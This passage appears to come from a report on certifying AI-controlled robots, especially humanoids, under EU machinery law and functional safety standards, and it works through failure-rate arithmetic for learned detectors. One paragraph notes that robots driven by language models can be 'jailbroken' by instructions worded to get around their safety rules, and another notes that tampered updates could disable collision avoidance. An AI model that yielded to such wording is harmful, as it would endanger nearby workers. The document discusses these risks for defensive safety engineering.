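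Certificates treat design errors and random faults separately. Sonair's (2026) type certificate for an ultrasonic sensor has one entry for design errors, where the company's process met the SIL 2 requirements, and another for random faults. All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots* gives the sensor's rate of dangerous failures as below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the range for PL d.

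A learned detector can also misjudge a scene when its hardware works and its software runs as built. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) describes how an experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her, but the system kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds before the impact.

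The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is India's unchanged edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI in safety functions. It defines a systematic failure as one with a deterministic cause, which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove. Misjudgements fit this definition, since a frozen detector will normally misjudge the same image every time. But the usual methods against design errors work badly here, for reasons the report explains:

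- **No detailed specification exists.** "Detect every person" leaves open what a person can look like, for example in a wheelchair. The training images take the place of a specification.
- **Corrections affect each other.** If engineers add images of crouching workers, retraining may also change how the detector responds to workers carrying ladders.
- **Testing the code is not enough.** Engineers can run every line of a neural network's program and still have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

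### Testing alone takes too long

The most direct evidence would come from running robots and counting dangerous failures. If failures happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous failures is below λ, the maker needs to test for long enough that a robot with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of finishing without one. The minimum test time is T = ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ. For a rate of one failure in a million hours, this means about 3 million failure-free hours, which would take one robot running day and night about 342 years, or 1,000 robots 125 days. If one dangerous failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 198 days for the same fleet.

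The example robot receives new weights every three months, so the maker could not finish testing one version on 1,000 robots before the next replaced it. The maker would need nearly 1,400 robots running without a break. Testing in an empty warehouse would also not show whether the robots detect people.

The detector's own error rate can be compared with the same limit. Suppose it misses one person in 10,000 encounters and the robot has 20 encounters an hour:

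20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002 misses per hour

A detector that is right 99.99% of the time misses people 2,000 times as often as the PL d limit would allow. To stay within the limit, it could miss no more than one person in 20 million encounters. Showing this in a test would take about 60 million encounters without a miss. China's 90% minimum for grasping is a far lower standard of reliability.

Many misses are harmless, because the person is walking away or the detector finds them a moment later while the robot still has room to stop. If only one miss in 100 left the robot on course to hit somebody, the rate of dangerous misses would be 0.00002 per hour, still 20 times the limit. The maker has to be careful not to count the same deduction twice. For example, engineers already consider a worker's chance of jumping aside when they choose the required grade, so it should not be deducted from the failure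 rate as well.

### What the calculations assume

Both calculations assume that encounters are independent, which is why they are based on encounters rather than camera images. If a detector missed a person in one image out of 100 and the images were independent, it would miss ten in a row only once in 10²⁰ attempts. But ten images taken within a third of a second show the same person in the same posture and light, so a detector that fails on the first will probably fail on the rest. Encounters can be related too, so 50 passes by the same worker at the same low shelf in one morning are not 50 independent tests.

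The software must stay the same during the test, and the test sites must resemble the places where the robot will work. A detector's overall miss rate p is an average over different types of encounter:

p = Σ wₛ × pₛ

Here wₛ is the share of encounters of type s, and pₛ is the miss rate for that type. Suppose 1% of encounters involve someone crouching in poor light, and the detector misses one in 100 of these people. These misses alone would occur in one of every 10,000 encounters. In a warehouse where 5% of encounters are of this type, they would be five times as frequent. The overall miss rate therefore depends on where the detector is used, so a maker cannot print a single figure on a data sheet that holds for every site.

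TR 5469 recommends that test data include rare but serious situations more often than they occur in practice. This helps engineers find weaknesses, but the average from such a test is no longer the rate to expect in the warehouse. Engineers have to convert it with the formula above, which requires knowing how often each situation occurs in the warehouse.

Testers also need a way to notice when the cameras miss someone. A conventional scanner running alongside the cameras can provide a reference and protect people during the test, but it can't reveal anyone both systems miss.

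### Should the hardware limits apply to misjudgements?

A robot that misjudges the scene can injure a worker just as badly as one with a faulty relay. If the risk assessment relies on the robot stopping, it therefore seems reasonable to count failures to stop from every cause and compare their total rate with the limit for PL d.

Many safety engineers would object that the hourly limits are for random faults. Conventional software does not get a failure rate for its design errors, and Ladkin reports that evaluating safety software statistically was still controversial in 2024. A conventional scanner's hourly failure rate also leaves out the limits of what it can detect. Assessors check those separately, using standard test pieces that Memmesheimer and colleagues describe. Some are black cylinders that reflect only 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers. Counting misjudgements in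 a neural network's hourly rate would therefore hold the network to a stricter rule than the scanner.

This objection is correct about how engineers use the limits, but the maker still has to measure misjudgements. Because engineers understand how light reflects from surfaces, they can infer that a scanner that detects the black cylinder at 4 metres will very probably detect a trouser leg there too. Tests of a camera system that recognises people by their appearance don't support the same inference, because detecting one person in one posture is little evidence that the system will detect another. The maker should therefore report the estimated rate of missed people separately from the hardware failure rate, and the assessor should judge both.

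Buyers can easily confuse the safety integrity level (SIL) of the hardware with the reliability of the AI model it runs. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a British summary of the draft third edition of IEC 61508, notes that hardware can have a SIL even when no safety method exists for the AI model running on it. An AI camera could therefore contain a SIL 2 computer although nobody has established how often the camera misses people.

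### What the standards offer instead

Several documents deal with AI and safety, but most are guidance or drafts:

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TR 22100-5 | Machine learning in the risk assessment of machines | Guidance, published in 2021 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Guidance, published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements for AI in safety functions, with examples | Draft |
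| IEC 61508, second edition | Electronic safety systems in general | In force since 2010 |
| IEC 61508, third edition | The same, with a clearer scope for AI | Final draft |
| IEC 62998-1 | Sensors that protect people | Draft |

ISO/TR 22100-5 explains how to consider machine learning in an ISO 12100 risk assessment. It excludes safety-related sensors and control systems, so it could help assess the VLA policy but not the person detector.

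TR 5469 is more useful because it sorts AI technology into classes according to whether engineers can show that it is safe. In Class I, existing standards are sufficient. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer has checked may belong here. In Class II, existing standards are only partly sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that cover the rest. In Class III, there are no known methods that would be suitable. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition places deep learning models in Class II or III, so the person detector's class would depend on whether its maker can find methods that reduce the risk enough.

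The report also classifies AI by how closely it is involved in safety. Its example scheme allows a learned model to make decisions within a safety function only if the model has finished learning before use. A model may learn during use only if engineers isolate it so that it cannot affect the safety function. The example robot's detector could qualify if the maker retrains it centrally and assesses each version, but not if it keeps learning in the warehouse.

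For Class II, the report gives four questions about the test data. Applied to a crouching worker, they are roughly:

- Do the data include every dangerous situation from the risk assessment, such as a worker crouching in the robot's path?
- Do they cover reasonable variations, such as different clothing, light and distance?
- Are there enough varied examples of each situation?
- Does the result stay the same when the image changes slightly?

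A maker can simulate situations that would be too dangerous to stage, but it must show that the simulated results match real-world results. The target failure rate and the desired confidence should determine how much test data is needed, as in the calculations above.

The report applies better to some learned parts than to others. Ladkin argues that it treats AI as a store of knowledge that another program consults, for example to get a prediction. An adaptive controller sends commands to motors or control surfaces and then receives sensor readings of their effects, so Ladkin concludes that the report's reasoning does not automatically apply to it. A humanoid's learned balance controller works in a similar loop, and the robot may need that controller to stop safely.

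TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot comply with it. The TS 22440 series is meant to provide requirements. According to BSI, the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that supervise AI, and AI as a development tool. Comments on Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

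The second edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a way to correct faults, and does not recommend it at SIL 2 or above. That entry does not cover cameras that detect people, and TR 5469 says it is under review. The standard also does not recommend dynamic reconfiguration at SIL 2 or above, and TR 5469 places robots that change their own weights in that category.

IEC lists a clearer scope for AI among the main changes in the third edition. According to the BSI summary, the standard will cover Class I software, and Class II software if the developer also meets the requirements of TS 22440, but it offers no equivalent route for Class III software. The final draft of Part 2, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, reached the formal approval stage in May 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the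 expected publication date for the new edition. If TS 22440 comes out later, developers of Class II software will have to wait for the rest of their requirements.

The sensor standard, IEC 62998-1, is also changing. The Slovenian listing for its draft, IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), says the text will relate the performance of sensors that protect people to PL and SIL. This could eventually give makers of learned detectors a more suitable measure than the hourly rate of hardware faults.

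### Adding a conventional sensor

A second sensor can reduce the number of missed people considerably, if it fails in different situations. The rate at which both sensors miss someone is

both miss = n × p × q

Here n is the number of encounters per hour, p is the learned detector's miss rate, and q is the fraction of the detector's misses that the scanner also misses. If n is 20, p is one in 10,000 and q is one in 1,000, the detector and scanner together miss 0.000002 people per hour. That is twice the PL d limit, while the rate for the detector alone is 2,000 times the limit.

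The result depends on q, the share of people missed by the cameras whom the scanner also misses. This may be much higher than the scanner's ordinary miss rate, because some people, such as a worker lying half behind a pallet, are difficult for both sensors to detect. If q were one in ten, the combined rate would be 200 times the limit.

Adding another neural network is less reliable, because two networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes. TR 5469 therefore recommends variety in training data, development teams and sensors. It also warns against relying on a model's own confidence, since classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs".

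### Certified products and published tests

At least one company reports a certificate for a learned safety function. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people in a dangerous area and stops the machine within milliseconds. The company says the sensor is certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508 and is the first of its kind to be certified. No certifier's report on the sensor appears to be public, so outsiders cannot check which scenes the certifier tested or whether the SIL 1 rating accounts for people the sensor fails to detect.

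SIL 1 corresponds to PL b or c, so even a SIL 1 certificate that covered misjudgements would not reach the PL d the example robot needs. Such a certificate might be enough for a machine that can cause only minor injuries.

Sensors that measure distance have reached similar or higher grades. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports PL c for a camera that measures how long light takes to return, made by the German company SICK. Sonair's ultrasonic sensor has PL d. These certificates do not show that a neural network can recognise people reliably enough, though they are sometimes mentioned alongside AI for robots.

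The most detailed public test for visual person detection is in *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), from the German certification body DGUV Test. It applies to camera systems that warn the operators of machines such as excavators. A test person takes up at least 20 positions in the open and at least 10 partly hidden ones, each with and without a helmet and high-visibility clothing. Some of the postures, chosen at random, may be kneeling. The system must detect the person every time and must ignore a cylinder about the size of a small barrel, whereas tests for conventional scanners use cylinders to represent people.

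The procedure requires at least 60 successful detections. If these were independent and representative, they would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. The example robot would need a miss rate 1 million times lower to stay within the PL d limit at 20 encounters an hour. The procedure sets no PL and assumes that an operator is driving the machine, so this gap is not a fault in it. But a robot maker could not use the resulting certificate to show that a robot with no operator will stop for people.

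The test also takes place on a stationary machine, without heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. If the manufacturer later changes individual assemblies, DGUV Test examines only the differences. This is sensible for a new bracket or lens. But retraining can change how the system responds to any scene, so an assessor cannot limit a new test to the kinds of images on which the engineers meant to improve performance.

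Such tests fall short of demonstrating PL d, and research has not yet supplied the missing evidence. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a German project on camera-based person detection for robots that work alongside people. The project's system is still a prototype.

### Can the evidence be sufficient?

Supporters of learned safety functions propose to rely on more than test hours. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* describes a process that starts with safety requirements, then moves through data collection, the choice of algorithm, performance evaluation and measures against the remaining weaknesses. The maker then uses all this evidence to argue that the risk is acceptable. Courts and regulators accept comparable arguments about conventional software, which nobody can test completely either.

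Operating limits make this argument easier. If a warehouse keeps most people out of the robot's aisles and reduces encounters from 20 an hour to one, misses fall by the same factor. But if the robot misses one person in every 10,000 encounters, the hourly rate of misses would still be 100 times the PL d limit. Better lighting may help more if most misses happen in dark aisles. The maker can also lower the robot's speed, so that it still has room to stop after a late detection.

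Monitoring can then show whether the assumptions hold. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes comparing a robot's behaviour with a certified baseline and responding when the difference exceeds a set tolerance. If the warehouse has changed rather than the robot, the paper would require a new certification or revised limits on the approved operating conditions. It acknowledges that no single number can measure the difference, so operators would have to watch several indirect signs.

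Monitoring can expose a bad detector much sooner than it can confirm a good one. At the miss rate in the example, 1,000 robots running continuously would miss two people an hour, so a suitable reference sensor would reveal the problem on the first day. If the same fleet only just met the PL d limit, it would miss one person about every six weeks, and the maker would need months of data to be confident of the rate. A draft of IEC 61508-6 (IEC, 2025) includes guidance on estimating such rates from field data and on the assumptions and statistical limits of those estimates.

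Sceptics reply that a large file of evidence does not amount to an accepted method. Ladkin calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical systems. TR 5469 supports both sides. It offers methods for Class II but identifies none for Class III, and the developer has to argue which class a detector belongs to.

The sceptics are right about the example robot if its learned detector is the only thing that makes it stop for people. No public assessment shows a learned detector reaching PL d in an ordinary warehouse, and the calculations suggest that the gap is large. The supporters' approach is more convincing for a frozen detector in a restricted, well-lit area where the robot moves slowly and the required grade is low. A notified body could reasonably approve such a system based on its data, operating limits and monitoring, if the certificate names the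 version of the weights and the conditions in which the evidence is valid.

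## Keeping safety outside the learned model

If nobody can show that a neural network is reliable enough to protect people, engineers can try to build the robot so that nobody's safety depends on one. A learned policy moves the boxes, and a separate conventional system stops the robot before it can hurt anyone. This design benefits manufacturers, who could retrain the policy as often as they wanted without asking an assessor to examine it. It works well for robot arms bolted to the floor but is much harder to apply to the example robot, which walks and can pick up many kinds of object.

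### The argument and its premises

The case for leaving the policy uncertified runs as follows:

1. The learned policy may send any command at all to the motors.
2. A simple safety-rated system, which the policy cannot influence, measures distance, speed and force.
3. These three quantities reveal every serious danger in time.
4. The safety system can always bring the robot to a safe state.
5. Therefore the safety system needs certification, but the policy does not.

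A little mathematics shows why the conclusion follows. Let R be the set of states from which an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking, ends without hurting anyone. If xₜ is the robot's state at time t, uₜ is the policy's next command and f predicts the state that would follow, the safety system applies one rule:

carry out uₜ if f(xₜ, uₜ) ∈ R; otherwise start the manoeuvre

The policy can never take a robot that starts inside R out of it, because the safety system replaces any command that would do so. This holds however the policy chose uₜ, provided that engineers know which states belong to R and that the manoeuvre works without the learned model.

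For an arm behind a fence, R is easy to describe. It contains every state in which the gate is closed and nobody is inside. The policy may swing the arm wildly or throw a box, provided the fence can stop the box. Opening the gate cuts the power, so the gate only has to be far enough from the arm that the arm stops before someone entering can reach it.

A collaborative arm works without a fence. In one mode, speed and separation monitoring, a scanner measures how far away people are, and the arm slows or stops before anyone can touch it. In another, power and force limiting, the arm may touch people, but only below limits set for each body part. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, lists two more: the arm stands still while a person is in the shared space, or the person guides it by hand. All four modes rely on the arm staying where it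 is once its joints stop moving.

### A legged robot has no simple off state

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, set up a study group to find where existing standards fail for humanoids. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the group's conclusions that a humanoid with its motors off and all its joints braked is not necessarily in a safe state, and that engineers should generally assume a locked pose is unstable.

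The humanoids in the group's market survey are 163 centimetres tall and weigh 66 kilograms on average. If a robot of that weight topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases

66 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 450 joules

When the robot walks at 1.5 metres per second, its forward movement has an energy of about 74 joules. If it falls from a standing position, it releases about six times as much, even though a speed sensor reads zero just before the fall. Speed is therefore a poor measure of the danger to a worker standing next to the robot.

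The robot has to keep its balance while stopping, or it will fall. Prather and Keller therefore conclude that balancing is part of the safety system. On many humanoids a learned policy does the balancing, so the safety system includes a neural network even though it was supposed to work without one.

A manufacturer could use a conventional balance controller for emergency stops. That would remove the doubts about training data, but the controller would still be complex. It has to sense the robot's posture, predict its movement, plan a response and carry it out. Engineers find it hard to assign a performance level to such a chain of steps. When the IEEE group published its findings, there was no standard method for testing a balance function.

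The group also doubts that failures per hour are the right measure. A robot can fall even though no part has failed, because its balance depends on its posture, the floor and how hard something pushes it. Makers of self-driving cars face a similar problem and have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction. The group recommends a comparable approach for humanoids.

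Stopping can itself be dangerous. To stay upright, the robot may have to take a step or throw out an arm, and either movement could hit someone. Most safety standards require that a stop not introduce new hazards, but they do not explain how to choose between making a movement that could hit someone and letting the robot fall.

### EU rules on stability and stopping

Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable enough to avoid falling, overturning or moving uncontrollably during any action involving them. If a machine's shape does not make it stable enough, the manufacturer must provide a way to anchor it. Anchoring works for a tall press but not for a robot that has to walk, unless the robot hangs from an overhead rail.

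A stricter rule requires machines that present risks from lifting to stay stable even during foreseeable component failures. The rule arguably applies to the example robot when it raises a box to a shelf, and a failed knee motor is certainly foreseeable. Annex III's general principles soften such requirements. Where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the design must come as close to it as possible.

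A power failure must not create a hazardous situation or make the machine drop what it is holding. A humanoid therefore needs a gripper that stays closed without power. It probably also needs a reserve battery with enough energy to lower it safely to the ground.

The rules on emergency stops are more flexible. The stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary. A button that makes the robot sit down before cutting the power fits this wording better than one that cuts the power at once. For an ordinary stop, the manufacturer may keep the motors powered for operational reasons if the control system monitors and maintains the stop.

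However, these rules do not apply to a mobile machine's "travelling function". A separate provision requires the machine to slow down, stop and stay put safely under every load, speed, floor and slope that the manufacturer allows. Travelling and lifting are easy to tell apart on a forklift, which travels on wheels and lifts with a fork. But a humanoid may swing its arms to keep its balance, so one arm movement can be part of both travelling and lifting, and it is unclear which rule applies.

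### The standards being written for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill a gap in existing standards. According to a 2025 notice from MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial sites.

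The draft ISO standard applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It covers only workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access, and it excludes robots that move only under an operator's direct control. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a later Part 2 will cover how companies integrate it into an application. The published summary does not mention machine learning.

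Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a technology company that takes part in the drafting. By June 2026, national members were reviewing the text as a committee draft, a stage normally followed by a wider vote and final approval. On the three-year schedule, the standard would appear in mid-2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that no publication date had been announced. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that a parallel European project began in January 2026. That project could later allow the Commission to cite the standard as a harmonised one.

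Other drafts do not fill the gap in the meantime. ISO's working draft for industrial mobile robots excludes those with actively controlled stability. ISO is also drafting requirements common to service and industrial robots, but this general standard does not address a particular type of machine. The revision of ISO 13482, which was in final approval in September, covers service robots outside industry.

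The US standard R15.08-1 does not exclude legged robots. It requires industrial mobile robots to stay stable while travelling, but Prather and Keller found that it covers only one cause of tipping, a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. A robot could meet that requirement and still fall when somebody bumps into it.

The people working on these standards disagree about how specific the text should be. Novanta says the ISO group aims to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means, so that the standard does not hold back AI-driven control. The IEEE group wants more specific requirements, including criteria for checking the control, sensing and motion planning directly. It complains that rules for collaborative robots are far from setting a target success rate for detecting people. An outcome-based standard will probably last longer, but assessors can apply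 it consistently only if it also sets figures and test methods.

### Dangers that distance, speed and force do not reveal

Even if engineers solved the balance problem, the safety system would measure only how the robot moves. Some injuries come from what the robot handles or where it leaves things.

A robot hands a worker an open cup of nearly boiling water. Its hand moves slowly and presses lightly, and it has to come close to pass the cup. If the cup tips, the water scalds the worker even though every reading stays within its limit.

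A load can cause harm after the robot has gone. If the example robot leaves a 15-kilogram box half over the edge of a high shelf, the box may fall ten minutes later, when the robot is in another aisle and someone knocks the rack. Perlo and colleagues give a domestic example of a humanoid that does not predict that a full glass of milk will slide off a tilted table.

Chemicals are a third case. A robot told to combine half-empty bottles of cleaning fluid might pour bleach into an acidic descaler. The mixture would give off chlorine gas, which can injure people far beyond the reach of the robot's arms.

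Stopping a robot does not always make it safe. A robot that stops halfway through pouring keeps the bottle tilted, and one that stops while carrying a hot pan may leave it above someone's hands. The safe state depends on the task, so a controller without information about the task cannot always choose the right one.

The EU Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer to include a danger in the risk assessment even if its safety system cannot measure it. Annex III also has rules on injuries from very hot materials and on hazardous substances that a machine produces. ISO 25785-1 will be less help with these dangers because the committee draft excludes loads that can themselves be dangerous, such as acids and molten metals.

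Engineers can extend the conventional safety system to deal with particular hazards. A temperature sensor in the gripper could stop the robot from handing over anything above 45°C, and a scanner could read the labels on chemical containers. Putting a lid on a hot drink would be better, because it reduces the hazard by design. But each of these measures deals with a hazard that someone listed in advance, and a robot foundation model is useful because it can handle unforeseen objects and instructions.

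### Asking the model to recognise the hazard

The other option is to rely on the learned model to recognise that the cup is hot or the shelf is full. The separation argument then no longer holds for those hazards, because people's safety depends on the model. Researchers have begun to develop tests of this ability. Perlo and colleagues cite *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, by Sermanet and colleagues, as recent work on safety guardrails for robots that draws on real-world data. "Semantic safety" here means safety that depends on interpreting objects and instructions, which a force sensor cannot do.

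A good score on a benchmark of this kind would still be weak evidence for a safety function. Suppose a robot handles 100 objects an hour, one in 1,000 of them is dangerous if handled carelessly, and the model overlooks 1% of the dangerous ones:

100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.001 overlooked hazards per hour

One robot would overlook a hazard about every six weeks of continuous work, and a fleet of 1,000 would overlook one every hour. Most of these mistakes might injure nobody, but each robot's rate is 1,000 times the PL d limit.

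A robot may also recognise a hazard and still fail to avoid it. Its model may correctly answer that bleach and acid are dangerous together, but the robot may then fail to read a worn label and mix them. A benchmark of questions about photographs would count the answer as a success. To test the whole robot, researchers would have to let it act, in simulation or with harmless substitutes, and record what it did.

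Perlo and colleagues report that robots controlled by language models are also vulnerable to "jailbreaking", as the models themselves are. In jailbreaking, someone deliberately words an instruction to get around the safety rules. A conventional monitor such as a laser scanner does not process instructions, so no wording can make it let the robot run into somebody. This is a good reason to keep the scanner even on a robot whose model recognises hazards well.

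### Where research is thin

The review *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* helps show which parts of the separation argument researchers have examined. It began with 3,973 database records and kept 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 that clearly dealt with humanoid safety. Fifty of them are from 2025.

Most of the studies concern physical safety, which the review divides into avoiding collisions, softening impacts, and handling emergencies such as falls. These categories match what a conventional safety system can measure, and none specifically covers hot liquids, badly placed loads or chemicals. One system in the review uses cameras, sound and the robot's own sensors to detect mishaps such as a dropped object, but only after the object has started to fall.

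Far fewer studies dealt with cybersecurity and software, or with standards and regulation. Both gaps matter for the separation argument, which assumes that nothing can interfere with the safety system. According to the review, an attacker who tampers with a wireless software update could switch off collision avoidance. A manufacturer that sends new weights every three months must therefore make sure that the update channel cannot change the safety controller.

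Learned controllers can fail because of the chips they run on. In one experiment in the review, researchers ran learned control models on a small AI chip while bombarding it with neutrons to simulate long exposure to cosmic radiation. The chip's error rate was up to 18 times what international reliability standards allow. If a chip like this ran the balance controller, its errors could make the robot fall even if the training had been perfect.

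The review calls for safety benchmarks and risk assessment methods that explicitly account for learned controllers. It did not grade the quality of the studies and covers only work published in English. Companies also keep much of their safety research private, so manufacturers may know more about falls than has been published.

### Which robots the argument fits

Defenders of the separation argument can reply that the robot need not fall if it sits or kneels before the power goes off, much as Agility's Digit 5 is meant to sit down to avoid a collision. The safety system then only has to get the robot to the ground from any state in which it allows the policy to operate, which is a smaller engineering task than keeping the robot walking indefinitely. A conventional controller with its own reserve battery might do this even if a learned one handles ordinary walking.

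It is hard to know when it is too late for a robot to sit down safely. Researchers can calculate where a robot must place its foot to recover from a stumble, but Prather and Keller describe such calculations as minimum conditions, not as a measure of how stable the robot is. The scoping review mentions an algorithm that predicts falls more than a second ahead, but that may not be enough warning if sitting down takes two seconds. A robot that sits down without checking behind it could also land on a crouching worker.

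A second response is to set an exclusion zone around the robot. The IEEE group gives the example of a zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for the direction in which it is moving. When someone enters the zone, the robot plants both feet and holds a pose from which it would fall away from that person. This is sensible when one person is nearby, but it offers less protection when people stand on both sides.

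These zones take up a lot of space. If the example robot is as tall as the average humanoid and could fall forwards at the end of a stop, it must recognise an approaching person from about 5.2 metres away instead of about 3.6. Even when it stands still, its fall zone is more than 3 metres across, which would fill many warehouse aisles, and nobody could take a box from its hands without entering the zone.

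A third approach is to limit what the robot carries. If it carries only light, closed boxes of harmless goods, the load can't scald anyone or cause a chemical accident, and it does less damage if it falls. Badly stacked boxes are still a danger. The limit is also harder to enforce when the robot accepts open-ended instructions.

| Robot | Can it stop safely without a learned part? | Do distance, speed and force capture the danger? | Does the argument hold? |
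|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced arm moving closed boxes | Yes | Yes, for people outside the fence | Yes |
| Collaborative arm with light, blunt parts | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for the tasks assessed |
| Humanoid on a stable wheeled base, with closed boxes | Yes, within its load limit | Mostly, but not for badly placed boxes | Largely |
| Legged humanoid in an area closed to people | It may fall, but on nobody | Yes, if the barriers contain falls and thrown loads | Yes |
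| Legged humanoid among people | Only with a proven way of getting down | No, because it can fall from a standstill | Not yet |
| Any robot handling open hot liquids or reactive chemicals near people | Depends on the task | No | No |

The example robot's conventional controller would therefore have to make the robot sit down before cutting the power, and the maker would have to test this from many postures and with different loads. The VLA policy could then stay uncertified for collisions and falls. The maker would still need evidence that the policy leaves boxes where they will not later fall on someone.

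## Robots sold without one specific task

Under EU machinery law, a manufacturer is expected to know what its machine is for, but buyers value a robot foundation model partly because they can decide later what the robot will do. The manufacturer can make the example robot safer by limiting it to light, closed boxes, but a worker who can talk to the robot may ask it to do something else.

### Where the law relies on a stated purpose

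A product's purpose helps determine whether it is legally machinery. Under the main definition, the maker must have joined the parts for "a specific application", which the European Union explains in recital 21 as the "well-defined operations for which the product is designed". In its 2024 guide to the old Directive, which used the same words, the European Commission accepts applications as general as packaging materials or moving objects, so a robot for moving boxes easily qualifies. A robot advertised as able to help with anything is a harder case, though it would be odd to exclude a machine from the law for being too versatile. The law firm SKW Schwarz says humanoids generally count as machinery.

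A robot's purpose also determines what the manufacturer has to assess. The design requirements in Annex III apply only where a hazard exists under the conditions the manufacturer foresees, or in foreseeable abnormal situations. For example, a robot needs protection against splashes of hot oil if its purpose includes frying food, but not if it only moves boxes.

A maker can't avoid this work by writing a narrow manual, because the risk assessment must include reasonably foreseeable misuse. If abnormal use would create a risk, Annex III also requires the maker to design the machine to prevent that use.

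The European Union added a stricter rule for autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour. The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". The Regulation does not specify who defines these limits, but presumably the manufacturer does, since it has to set the limits of the machine in the risk assessment.

A robot's movement space is easier to limit than its task. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from the association of European farm machinery makers, describes robots that must stay within a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. A conventional controller could also stop a warehouse robot at the edge of a mapped area. But no simple sensor can measure whether the robot is still doing its task. Recital 12 gives some guidance by describing machines that work on defined tasks and learn new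 actions "in this context". A robot whose task is moving boxes can learn a new way to grip them and remain within that task, but climbing onto a rack to reach a box would probably fall outside it.

### What a spoken instruction changes

If a worker tells the example robot to clear an aisle that contains boxes, a leaking battery and a ladder with someone on it, the robot has to work out what "clear" includes. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that instructions carry unspoken expectations, such as not mixing bleach with ammonia when cleaning a kitchen. Circumstances also affect whether an action is safe. Turning off a building's electricity, for example, is safe only during scheduled maintenance.

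If a robot's manual allows workers to give it any job, asking it to pick up a battery is part of its intended use. If the manual limits it to handling boxes, the same request is misuse, but the maker could hardly call it unforeseeable, because a worker can misuse a robot that understands speech with a single spoken request. Misusing a metal press usually takes more effort, such as removing a guard.

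The maker could train the model to refuse such requests. But if the risk assessment relies on those refusals to protect people, refusing is a safety function performed by a learned model. If the model's behaviour is also self-evolving, a notified body would have to examine the part of the policy that interprets instructions. Limiting the robot to a fixed menu of jobs would avoid this, but buyers would lose the flexibility they wanted.

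Annex III's rules on control devices suit speech quite well, although they date from a time of buttons and levers. If one device can trigger several actions, the machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, require confirmation. If the action involves a hazard, only a deliberate command may trigger it. Assuming that a microphone counts as a control device, the robot should display "move battery to bay 4" and wait for a yes, and it should not act on a conversation it overhears. Confirmation catches misheard words, but it does not help when the worker wants the robot to do something dangerous.

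### Three ways to define the task

A maker could define the example robot's task in one of these ways:

- a closed list of, say, 20 jobs, such as moving sealed boxes from a shelf to a conveyor
- a class of actions with limits, such as picking up, carrying and putting down rigid, closed objects of up to 15 kilograms, below a set speed and force
- any instruction that the model accepts

The closed list fits the text best and is the easiest to test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 attempts at a job end dangerously, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a dangerous result. For 20 jobs, this means 6,000 attempts, or 100 hours at one minute each. This is only a first check, because one in 100 would be far too high a rate for a safety function.

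Adding jobs to the list may take more than repeating the same test. Memmesheimer and colleagues spent three years evaluating two cleaning robots and a library assistant in public places. Each use needed its own measures, but the procedure for choosing them carried over.

The class of actions probably satisfies the Regulation's text as well. "Task" is singular, but the Regulation does not limit it to one operation, and the Commission's guide accepts moving objects as an application. Self-driving vehicles offer a model for setting limits on use. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) takes its central term from a standard for automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a system is intended to function safely. Vehicle operators should exclude roads with conditions the vehicle can't handle, and a robot maker could likewise exclude dark aisles, wet floors and open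 containers.

If a conventional controller enforces the limits on speed and force, an assessor can test the controller instead of every job. The limits on objects are harder to test because they probably depend on a learned model. The paper on driving conditions investigates using learned vision-language models to recognise when a vehicle is outside its limits.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. If the class includes 10 actions, 50 kinds of object and 20 types of location, there are

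10 × 50 × 20 = 10,000 combinations

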